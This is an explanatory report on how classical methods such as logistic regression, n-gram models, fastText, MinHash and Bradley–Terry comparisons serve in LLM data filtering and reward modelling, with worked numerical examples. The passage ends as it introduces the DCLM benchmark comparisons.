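# Classical machine learning in the training of large language models: data filters and reward models

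## The training pipeline and the older methods used in it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Almost all are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the representation of each token draws on the tokens around it. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token on a very large collection of text, mostly web pages. In post-training, developers adapt the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

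Many of the methods used to train large language models are older and far simpler than the transformer. Before pre-training, linear classifiers and models based on counts of word sequences help select the web pages to train on. After pre-training, a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts people's preferences into a numerical reward, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to score well on that reward.

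In this report, "classical" refers to five families of methods. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of features through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. An n-gram model counts runs of n consecutive words or characters and predicts text from those counts. The k-means algorithm sorts points into k groups, each centered on the average of its points. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Paired-comparison models infer a score for each item from a record of which item beat which.

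The text classifier fastText is a borderline case. It dates from 2016 and learns its word vectors from data, as neural networks do. But it only averages those vectors and applies a linear classifier to the result, so it belongs with the older methods.

| Stage | What happens | Older method at work |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | A crawler saves the page and a parser strips the HTML | None |
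| Language filter | Only pages in the wanted languages stay | fastText or an n-gram classifier |
| Rule-based filters | Thresholds on length, symbols and repetition | None (hand-set rules) |
| Deduplication | Copies and near-copies go | Hashing of n-grams |
| Quality filter | Each page gets a score | Linear classifier, tree ensemble or n-gram model |
| Mixing | Developers set the share of each source and topic | Regression, k-means |
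| Pre-training | The model learns next-token prediction | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate example answers | None |
| Preference collection | People compare two answers | Paired comparison, as the form of the data |
| Reward model | A model learns to score answers | Bradley–Terry loss on a transformer |
| Reinforcement learning | The language model learns to earn high scores | None, though a KL penalty is common |

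### The path of a web page

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for most steps of the pipeline behind an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. We can use these counts to estimate the chance that a page, such as an amateur's guide to re-caning a chair, makes it through the pipeline.

The page comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is the source of most open pre-training collections. The Olmo team took 104 snapshots of the archive, up to the end of 2024, and extracted the plain text, which gave 252.6 billion documents. A blocklist of addresses then removed spam and adult sites, and fixed rules removed pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, repeated themselves or contained common spam phrases. These steps involve no learning. The chair page then goes through its first older model, a fastText language classifier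 that keeps only English text. A last set of rules works sentence by sentence. Together the rules and the language classifier cut the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents.

Deduplication comes next. Removing exact copies cut the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents. For near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different footers, the team used MinHash, which treats each document as a set of n-grams. The similarity of two documents is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in either. Computing this for every pair among billions of documents is infeasible, so MinHash applies a random hash function to all the n-grams of a document and keeps only the smallest value. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their similarity, so the values from a few hundred hash functions form a compact fingerprint for estimating it.

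In practice, engineers group the values into bands and compare only documents that agree on every value in at least one band. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), a paper on data mixing, uses typical settings of 24-grams and 260 hash functions in 20 bands of 13, with a target similarity of 90%. With these settings, two documents of similarity s become a candidate pair with probability 1 − (1 − s^13)^20. This is 99.7% for s = 0.9, about 38% for s = 0.75 and 0.2% for s = 0.5, so the cut-off is fairly sharp, but some pairs below the target similarity still become candidates.

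MinHash reduced the Olmo pool to 9.8 billion documents. A third pass looked for repeated strings of 500 or more bytes, mostly boilerplate, and removed 14% of the remaining text. The number of documents fell only slightly, to 9.7 billion.

Two more fastText models then process the chair page. One assigns it to one of 24 topics, and the other, trained to distinguish question-and-answer and chat data from ordinary web text, gives it a quality score. The team divided the pages in each topic into 20 tiers by score, making 480 bins in all.

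The mixing step uses the bins. Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small language models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures of sources and topics. For each test task, they fitted a regression that predicts the result from the mixture, and then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. A page's quality tier determines how often it appears. In one example curve from the report, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. Under that curve, the chair page would be dropped if it scored at the 30th percentile.

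About one in eighty of the web documents that entered the pipeline, 3.15 billion in all, contributed at least one token to the final mix. They supply 76% of its 5.9 trillion tokens. Hand-set rules, the language check and exact deduplication removed most of the documents before any quality classifier ran. But the quality classifier handles the pages that are hardest to tell apart, and its score also determines how often each is repeated.

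Other teams arrange the steps differently. For a Turkish model, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks language first, applies rules and a learned quality filter in the same pass, and removes near-duplicates last. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, describes a quality classifier that is older in style than fastText. It is a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, and it uses statistics about the characters, words and sentences of a page. People labelled the training data. Filters also vary in how much text they remove. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, a fastText quality classifier removes only about 3% of the English corpus.

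### Logistic regression on word counts

The simplest learned quality filter is a logistic regression whose input is a bag of words: a list of how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs in the page, with no record of word order. The classifier has one weight for every word, plus a constant b. For a page with counts x₁, x₂ and so on, it computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and passes the sum through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

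To find the weights, engineers collect labeled pages. The label y is 1 for a page from the reference set of good-quality texts and 0 for an ordinary crawled page. The log loss measures the error on one page and equals −ln p when y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y = 0, where p is the predicted probability that y = 1. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss than undecided predictions. For a reference page, the loss is 4.6 if p = 0.01 and 0.69 if p = 0.5.

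Training lowers the loss in steps, each moving the weights slightly against the slope of the loss. For logistic regression, the slope with respect to a weight is (p − y) times the count of that weight's word.

Suppose the chair page is in the reference set and the vocabulary has three words. The page contains "weave" once, "click" twice and "the" three times. The current weights are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the constant is 0. The sum is 0.5 − 1.0 + 0 = −0.5, the predicted probability is 0.378 and the loss is 0.974. Since y = 1, the error p − y is −0.622. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.0622 times its word's count.

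| Feature | Count | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| weave | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| click | 2 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| the | 3 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| constant | 1 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

For the same page, the new sum is 0.43, the probability is 0.607 and the loss is 0.500. One step has moved the page to the correct side of the decision boundary. The weight for "the" changed most, although the word is no evidence of quality. Ordinary pages also use it often, so training on them lowers its weight again, and after many pages the weight should settle near zero. A word that is more frequent in spam keeps a negative weight.

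Real vocabularies are much larger. The web contains many millions of distinct strings, counting misspellings, and far more if the features include n-grams. These restore a little of the lost word order by making a phrase such as "not good" its own feature. Feature hashing avoids the need for a dictionary by using a fixed function to map every word or n-gram to one of, say, a million slots, each with its own weight. Unrelated words sometimes share a slot, which reduces accuracy somewhat, but memory use stays fixed.

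The output p of such a classifier also gives an estimate of a density ratio, which is the probability of a text under one distribution divided by its probability under another. If the training set holds as many reference pages as ordinary ones and the classifier is well fitted, p/(1 − p) estimates the density ratio between the reference set and the crawl. A score of 0.8 then means that texts like the one scored are about four times as common in the reference set as in the crawl. The sum z is the logarithm of the estimated ratio. A "quality" score of this kind therefore measures how closely a text resembles the texts the engineers chose as their reference.

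Word counts don't capture the similarity in meaning between "weave" and "braid". An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network computes to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the embedding lengths for common models, from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. Logistic regression can use embeddings as features in place of word counts without any other change to the method.

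### The path of a human judgement

Supervised fine-tuning follows pre-training and teaches the model to imitate good example answers. These answers are expensive to write, and there is no single correct answer for qualities like tone or politeness. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons next.

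*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, describes how the team assembled 82,000 pairs of answers. One source was HelpSteer3, an open collection in which annotators rate each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team discarded ties, which reduced the collection from 40,000 pairs to 36,000, and combined the rest with other data. Some of the 82,000 pairs were made without human judgement, by having a stronger model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and labelling that answer as worse than a weaker model's answer to the real prompt.

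The pairs train a reward model, which gives a prompt and an answer a single score. NVIDIA's version is a transformer with 72 billion parameters and a linear predictor on its last hidden layer, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one answer beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, and training maximises the probability of the choices in the data. Liu and colleagues show that with fixed embeddings this is exactly logistic regression, using the difference between two embeddings as input instead of word counts. In practice, training also adjusts the transformer. This loss treats the annotator's 2 only as a win for the second answer, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. However, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the paper behind the collection, also reports reward models trained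 with a scaled version of the loss.

During reinforcement learning, the next stage, the policy (the language model being trained) writes eight answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the policy so that answers scoring above the mean become more likely. The annotator's opinion is now only one small influence on the scores, and no person will see the answers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers rarely run the sequence only once in production, because they keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

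Many pipelines limit how far this last step moves the model by using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over draws from the first distribution. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each before training, and answers "yes" with probability 0.9 afterward. The divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence of the old model from the new is 0.51 nats, so the measure is not symmetric.

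The usual objective is the expected reward minus τ times this divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the shift raises the expected reward by 0.4. The penalty is 0.18 with τ = 0.5, so the shift is worth making, but with τ = 2 it is 0.74, which outweighs the gain. The penalty is common but optional, and the Nemotron-Cascade team removed it entirely.

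### Whole models and borrowed loss functions

Older methods are still used as complete models to filter web pages. The fastText classifiers in Olmo 3 and the random forest in PLLuM compute a page's score directly from features that an engineer could list. They need little enough compute to run on billions of pages. Because they rely on word counts and surface statistics, they can give a low score to a good explanation in unusual vocabulary or a high score to a poor page with the right words.

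The reward model keeps only its loss function from the older methods. The rest is a modern transformer, which accounts for much of the model's accuracy. With the same loss, the Nemotron-Cascade team's score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 92.0 with a 7-billion-parameter transformer to 95.2 with a 72-billion-parameter one. A larger transformer does not remove the assumptions in the loss, though. Every answer still gets one number, and only the differences between numbers matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predicted preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, therefore recommends that developers judge a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effect on the trained model, and not treat the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

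The division is not strict. Olmo 3's topic classifier began as a transformer, but it was too slow for the full pool, so the team trained a fastText model to copy its labels. For a Japanese model, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, scored the quality of 24.5 billion web documents with a small, fine-tuned BERT-type transformer and used no fastText model for that step.

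Reward models are changing too. Both Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 use direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry loss. The score becomes the logarithm of a density ratio between the policy and its starting point. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), published three months after the first report, departs further from the older methods. It takes its RLHF rewards from a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a score.

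## Language identification and n-gram filters

The first trained model in most web pipelines is a language identifier, which relies mainly on character n-grams, or runs of n consecutive characters. The word "cane", for example, contains the two-character runs "ca", "an" and "ne" and the three-character runs "can" and "ane". The frequency of each run differs greatly between languages. Misspelled and unfamiliar words still contain many common runs, so an identifier can often recognize their language.

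Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *GlotLID*, describe a fastText classifier that covers 1,665 languages. It has a vector of 256 numbers for each frequent word and for runs of two to five characters. From the average of a text's vectors, it computes one score z for each language, and the softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to more than two classes, converts the scores into probabilities:

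p(language k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

If three languages have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The pipeline accepts the most probable language if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise treats the language as undetermined. It would keep this text at a threshold of 0.5 and drop it at 0.7.

Developers have often used one confidence threshold for every language. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual web collection, cites 0.7 for the older collection mC4 and 0.5 for CC-100. The FineWeb2 team instead trained language models on data in nine languages, filtered at different thresholds, to find a suitable one for each language.

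### Rare languages and the base rate

Two numbers describe an identifier's errors on a given language. The recall r is the share of pages in that language that get the right label. The false-positive rate f is the share of all other pages that wrongly get the same label. If the language makes up a share x of the web, the precision of the resulting collection (the share of it that really is in the language) is

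precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give an example with 100 billion web pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language. An identifier with 99% recall finds 9,900 of them. A false-positive rate of 0.01% adds about 10 million pages in other languages, so only about one in a thousand of the collected pages is in the target language. For even half of them to be in the target language, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in ten million.

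The table applies the formula to other cases, with recall fixed at 99%.

| Share of web pages in the language | Precision if f = 0.01% | Precision if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Caswell and colleagues at Google used a language identifier on a crawl of about 100 billion documents. The identifier had a median F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.8% on held-out test text. Yet for many of the rarer languages, human checkers found that only about 5% of the collected text was in the right language.

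The errors were systematic. Half of the text labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "essa", "ess" and "sa" are among the most common n-grams in Oromo. Most of the text labelled as Chechen was Russian with a space between every letter. Nigerian Pidgin is so close to English that mislabelled English pages far outnumbered the Pidgin ones. Word lists for each language and a transformer-based identifier raised the median precision from 5.5% to 71.2%, but transformers take far more compute to run.

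### Identifiers in use in 2025 and 2026

Language identifiers have improved, but they are still less accurate on web text than on clean test text. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues had volunteers, mostly native speakers, label web text in 109 languages, and then tested eight identifiers on the resulting 373,230 lines. GlotLID's average F1 on the languages it covers was 96.5% on a standard set of professionally translated sentences and 68.6% on the web lines. CLD2, an older Google identifier, reached 79.3% on the web lines, but it covers only 68 of the 109 languages, while GlotLID covers 96. The web scores may overstate accuracy, because existing identifiers were used to select most of the pages that the volunteers labelled.

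Large language models did not do better than GlotLID. On a sample from six test sets, GPT-5 scored 91.8% on 76 widely supported languages, while GlotLID scored 93.5%. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6% and GlotLID scored 90.6%. The sample included Bible text, which is also a large part of GlotLID's training data, so the gap on African languages probably overstates GlotLID's advantage on ordinary pages.

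FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, because the older 176-language fastText model covered too few languages and transformers were too slow. The HPLT project, which also builds multilingual web collections, used a fastText classifier called OpenLID-v2 for its third release. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the "Bosnian" in that release was Serbian in Latin script. OpenLID-v2 had a label for Serbian only in Cyrillic script, so it assigned Serbian pages in Latin script to other languages. Ligurian, a language of northern Italy, served as a "trash bin" for computer code, broken text and languages that the classifier did not cover.

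OpenLID-v3 adds Latin-script Serbian and a "not a language" class. For its fourth release, HPLT keeps a page only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agree on the language. Requiring agreement gave the lowest false-positive rate on three general benchmarks. But on a test set of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, the two classifiers never agreed on a correct label, so the rule would have kept none of the text under its correct language.

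### N-gram language models and perplexity

Much of the text in the right language is still spam, menus or lists of keywords. An n-gram language model can score text with little computation. It estimates the probability of each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a corpus. For example, a bigram model (n = 2) might use a corpus of three sentences: "weave the cane", "soak the cane" and "weave the seat". The word "the" occurs three times and "seat" follows it once, so the simplest estimate of the probability of "seat" after "the" is 1/3. The word "soak" never follows "the", so its estimate is zero, and so is the probability of any sentence that contains "the soak".

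Kneser–Ney smoothing solves this by subtracting a discount D from every count and sharing out the probability this frees:

P(w | v) = max(c(v, w) − D, 0) / c(v) + λ(v) × P_cont(w)

Here c(v, w) counts how often w follows v, and c(v) counts how often v occurs. The factor λ(v) equals D times the number of different words seen after v, divided by c(v), which makes the probabilities sum to 1. P_cont(w) is the number of different words seen before w, divided by the number of different word pairs in the corpus. "Francisco" may be common in a corpus, but it nearly always follows "San", so its P_cont is low and it gets little probability after other words.

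If we count the start and end of a sentence as words, the small corpus has eight different pairs. With D = 0.5, the new sentence "soak the seat" gets these probabilities:

| Step | From the discounted count | From smoothing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → soak | 0.5/3 = 0.167 | 1/3 × 1/8 = 0.042 | 0.208 |
| soak → the | 0.5/1 = 0.500 | 1/2 × 2/8 = 0.125 | 0.625 |
| the → seat | 0.5/3 = 0.167 | 1/3 × 1/8 = 0.042 | 0.208 |
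| seat → end | 0.5/1 = 0.500 | 1/2 × 2/8 = 0.125 | 0.625 |

Perplexity summarises how badly the model predicts a text of N steps:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

The product of the four probabilities is 0.0170, so the perplexity is 0.0170^(−1/4) = 2.77, the same as for a choice among 2.77 equally likely words at every step. The scrambled sentence "seat the soak" contains no pair from the corpus, so all its probability comes from smoothing, and its perplexity is 13.9.

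Larger models work the same way. A 5-gram model starts with four words of context and falls back to three, two, one and none. Developers of web filters mostly build these models with KenLM, a library that Kenneth Heafield published in 2011. It runs on ordinary processors.

### Perplexity filters from CCNet to BhashaKritika

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues at Facebook AI, 2019) established the usual recipe. The team processed monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with about 3 billion pages. They first removed duplicate paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text. This also improved the language labels, because it removed the English cookie warnings and menus that appear on many pages in smaller languages. A fastText identifier then labelled each page by language, and the pipeline dropped pages with a score of 0.5 or less.

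For each of 48 languages, the team trained a 5-gram Kneser–Ney model on Wikipedia, computed the perplexity of each page, and used the scores to divide the pages into three equal bands called head, middle and tail. Each language needed its own cut-offs because the Wikipedias differ so much in size. By the paper's count, the English model was trained on 534 million units of text and the Gujarati model on 12 million. The n-gram model took only 13% of the processing time in the main step.

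To test the bands, Wenzek and colleagues trained fastText word vectors on each and measured how well the vectors solved analogies. English accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. The range was narrower in Polish, from 65.3% for the head to 59.9% for the tail. Because these tests used word vectors, they are weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a modern language model. The team kept the tail because some of it was good text.

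The method is still in use, sometimes on text other than web pages. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 540 billion tokens in Indian languages, written or translated by language models. The team, at the Indian company Krutrim, used KenLM to train a 5-gram Kneser–Ney model on 14.5 million texts from Wikipedia, two web collections and earlier synthetic data. For each language, they set the default cut-off at the 80th percentile of perplexities on a held-out validation set.

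This rule would reject a fifth of the validation texts. Yet the whole pipeline, which also includes a language check, hand-set rules and a fastText quality classifier, discarded only 1.45% to 4.8% of the generated text, depending on its type. The synthetic text must therefore have been more predictable to the n-gram model than the validation text, as expected of text from a language model.

### Selection by comparing two models

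Perplexity under one model mixes up two things: how much a text differs from the reference set and how hard it is to predict in general. Robert Moore and William Lewis proposed a correction in 2010. They train one n-gram model on the reference set and another on general text, and score each text s by the difference in cross-entropy:

score(s) = H_ref(s) − H_gen(s), where H(s) = −(1/N) ln P(s)

Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so the Moore–Lewis score is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's perplexity under the reference model to its perplexity under the general model. A low score means the text is more typical of the reference set than of general text. For example, a guide to re-caning chairs with a perplexity of 400 under the reference model and 900 under the general model scores ln(400/900) = −0.81. A cookie notice with a perplexity of 150 under the reference model and 60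 under the general model scores +0.92. A filter that used only the reference model would rank the cookie notice higher, but the Moore–Lewis score ranks the guide higher. With its sign reversed, the score is the logarithm of an estimated density ratio, averaged over the words.

*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023) applies the same idea to whole web collections with a method called DSIR, which hashes the single words and word pairs of each text into 10,000 slots. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) gives the example of "I love Montreal", which has three words and two pairs. Both pairs happen to land in the same slot, so that slot has a count of 2.

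DSIR then estimates how often each slot occurs in the target text and in the raw collection. If z_j is a text's count for slot j, its importance weight is

w = ∏ (target frequency of slot j / raw frequency of slot j)^(z_j)

The method draws texts at random without replacement, with chances proportional to their weights, so some texts with low weights are still selected. The logarithm of a text's weight w is a weighted sum of its n-gram counts, as in logistic regression, but each coefficient comes directly from two frequency tables and needs no iterative training. For the Pile, a large open text collection, fitting the frequencies took one minute, computing the weights 4.36 hours and drawing the sample six minutes.

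The length of a text has a large effect on its weight because the formula multiplies over every n-gram. If a text has a weight of 1/4, the same text written out ten times has a weight of about one in a million. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found that a length bias explains much of DSIR's weak result in their tests. They used the text of seven benchmarks as the target and trained models on 70 billion tokens selected from FineWeb-Edu, an English collection that had already passed an educational-quality filter. At 1.34 billion parameters, DSIR's selection gave an average accuracy of 60.2% on the seven benchmarks, against 59.1% for random selection. At 3.33 billion parameters, both gave 62.8%.

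On four other benchmarks, DSIR did worse than random selection in every comparison. A simpler filter based on single-word frequencies did better on the seven targets, with 61.9% and 64.6%. But both methods had access to the benchmarks' own text, so Kim and colleagues treat the gains as an upper limit.

### Where perplexity misjudges a page

A 5-gram model predicts each word from only the previous four, so it cannot detect that a sentence has already appeared. A page that repeats one well-formed sentence two hundred times gets about the same perplexity as the sentence alone. Pipelines therefore need separate rules against repetition. Fluent advertising is also a problem, because its grammar and vocabulary resemble those of good text.

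Conversely, good text in an unusual style can score poorly. In CCNet, blog comments that read like speech and specialist forums full of jargon ended up in the tail because their vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's. The guide to re-caning chairs could easily end up there too.

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, address the advertising problem with a second model. They trained a "good" 6-gram model on scientific papers and textbook-style text, and a "bad" one on tweets and spam. After rescaling each model's perplexities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they compute

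score = 0.7 × (good perplexity) − 0.3 × (bad perplexity)

and keep the texts with the lowest scores. This is close to the Moore–Lewis method, with bad text in place of general text. The test used 211 million web documents that already had scores for educational value. Among the 30% of documents that each filter ranked best, the team counted what share of all the high-scoring documents it had kept.

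| Filter | Share of high-scoring documents kept |
|---|---|
| KenLM trained on Wikipedia | 55.3% |
| Good KenLM alone | 70.6% |
| fastText trained on the same good and bad text | 74.6% |
| Good and bad KenLM together | 81.9% |

Running both models on a 128-core machine took 65 minutes and cost $2.50, compared with 37 minutes and $1.42 for the good model alone. The combined filter removed an online casino advertisement that the good model missed. It also removed a chatty family anecdote, so it may worsen the problem with informal writing. The team did not train a language model on the filtered text, so the result shows only that the filter agrees better with an existing measure of educational value.

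*Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that uses token frequencies without any context. The filter computes each token's share of the corpus, called its prior, and then the mean of the log priors and the standard deviation of the priors for each document. Ordinary prose mixes common words such as "the" with rarer ones in fairly stable proportions, so both numbers tend to fall near the corpus median. The filter discards the documents furthest from the median in either direction. For example, a page of blank lines has too high a mean, and a bare list of nouns has an unusual standard deviation.

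The team used each method to select half of a 6-billion-token corpus and trained models on the selected text. The scores below are averages over 20 benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

| Filter | Filtering time | 137M-parameter model | 1.5B-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.96 | 5.78 |
| DSIR | 4 hours | 5.60 | 7.56 |
| Transformer perplexity | 216 GPU hours | 5.26 | 8.22 |
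| Token priors | 0.25 hours | 6.65 | 9.20 |

The claimed thousandfold speed-up is relative to a 137-million-parameter transformer. The perplexity filter tested in DCLM, a 2024 benchmark for data selection, also used a transformer, with 154 million parameters. Seo and colleagues did not compare their method with KenLM, which already needs little compute and runs on ordinary processors. All the scores are close to guessing, and the unfiltered data gave the best results on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and code, where the larger model scored 13.2 with unfiltered data and 11.1 with data filtered by token priors.

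The mean log prior is what a unigram model would use to compute perplexity, so the method relies on an even simpler n-gram model. It ignores word order, so "soak the seat" and "seat the soak" get identical scores. Scores also depend on the rest of the corpus. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter marked nearly all of it as noise, but once the share passed 20%, it flagged Chinese text at about the same rate as random selection would. They consider it an advantage that the filter flags small amounts of Chinese, because a model can learn little from them. However, a developer who wants to keep rare languages has reason to separate the languages before filtering.

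## Quality classifiers trained on reference texts

A quality classifier scores each web page by how closely it resembles a reference set. Most of the classifiers in this section are linear models of words and word pairs, and they have changed little since 2020. The reference sets have shifted from encyclopedias to chat data to test questions, and in the experiments below the choice of reference set seems to matter more than the type of classifier.

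### The GPT-3 filter

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter that OpenAI applied to Common Crawl for GPT-3. The filter scores each page with a logistic regression on hashed word counts. For positive examples, the team used Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages.

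The last step is random. For each page, the program draws a number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are very large, and keeps the page if the draw exceeds 1 minus the score. In NumPy, the Python library that the team used, the draws start at 0 and exceed a value x with probability (1 + x)^(−α). For a page with score s, x is 1 − s, so

P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

Brown and colleagues set α to 9 to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText. At a score of 0.9, the filter keeps a page with probability 1.1^(−9), or 42%. The probability is 2.6% at a score of 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. The team wanted mostly high-scoring pages, plus a few that look unlike the reference set.

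This rule departs from the density ratio that the classifier estimates. If the training set held equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the estimated ratio is 9 at a score of 0.9 and 1 at a score of 0.5. Sampling in proportion to this ratio, as DSIR does, would keep pages scoring 0.9 nine times as often as pages scoring 0.5. The Pareto rule keeps them 16 times as often. But it reduces sampling less at very low scores. It keeps a page scoring 0.01 about one-thirteenth as often as a page scoring 0.5, while sampling by the density ratio would keep it one ninety-ninth as often.

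Brown and colleagues report that the filter improved the model's loss on text samples from outside the training distribution, but they give no figures. The training run used only 40% of the Common Crawl documents that passed the filter.

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, used the same rule for the web portion of their open text collection. They replaced the logistic regression with a fastText classifier on words and word pairs, and took their positive examples only from OpenWebText2, an open collection modelled on WebText. The last column of the table gives the share of crawled pages that their classifier would keep at each α. The other columns follow from the formula.

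| α | Kept at score 0.9 | Kept at score 0.5 | Kept at score 0 | Kept overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 67% | 50% | 58.9% |
| 2 | 83% | 44% | 25% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 30% | 12.5% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 62% | 13% | 3.1% | 12.4% |
| 7 | 51% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 9 | 42% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 6.0% |

We can also infer from the overall shares that the scores must be widely spread, with a minority of pages near the top. If every page scored 0.30, the filter would keep 58.9% of pages with α = 1 but only 0.9% with α = 9, far less than the actual 6.0%.

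Gao and colleagues chose α = 3 because it left the amount of text they needed. The filter is mild at that setting, since even a page with a score of 0 has a one in eight chance of staying.

### How fastText works

Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, introduced fastText as a fast baseline for text classification. As in language identification, the model averages the vectors of a text's words and n-grams, then applies a linear classifier and the softmax function:

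p = softmax(B A x)

Here x lists each feature's share of the text, A holds the vectors, and B holds the class weights. Training adjusts A and B together to reduce the log loss.

For example, the words in the text "weave the cane" might have the vectors (1.2, 0.3) for "weave", (0, 0) for "the" and (0.6, −0.3) for "cane". Their average is (0.6, 0). If the class weights are (2, 1) for reference text and (−1, 0) for ordinary text, the weighted sums are 1.2 for reference text and −0.6 for ordinary text. The difference is 1.8, so the probability that the text belongs to the reference set is σ(1.8) = 0.86.

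Each word's vector can be replaced by a single number, found by multiplying the vector by the difference between the two sets of class weights. This gives 3.9 for "weave", 0 for "the" and 1.5 for "cane", and the average is again 1.8. With two classes, a trained fastText model is therefore equivalent to a logistic regression on word frequencies. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) also concludes that the layer of vectors is not required for better accuracy. The vectors are more useful when there are many classes, as in language identification, because the model can use what it has learned from other classes to classify those with few examples.

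Repeating a page ten times leaves fastText's average almost unchanged, but with raw word counts it multiplies the page's weighted sum by ten. Leaving out the constant, a sum of 0.5 would become 5, raising the probability from 0.62 to 0.99.

The method is fast because each feature needs only one look-up and one addition, and the final classification is a small multiplication. Joulin and colleagues compared it with neural networks on several sets of reviews and other texts. On the largest set of Amazon reviews, fastText took 10 seconds to make one pass through the training data on 20 processor threads. A deep convolutional network took between 2 hours 45 minutes and 7 hours on a graphics card, depending on its depth. The deep network was slightly more accurate, at 95.7% against fastText's 94.6%. Without word pairs, fastText's accuracy fell to 91.2%.

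Joulin and colleagues doubted whether simple tasks such as sentiment classification were the right ones for judging deep networks. Telling a positive review from a negative one may require little more than recognizing certain words, and it is not obvious that the same is true of finding good training text.

### The DCLM comparisons

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a benchmark called DCLM for comparing training datasets. Every participant selects data from the same pool of Common Crawl text, trains the same model with the same settings and runs the same 53 tests, so differences in the results come mainly from the data. The experiments below use a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens and one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens.

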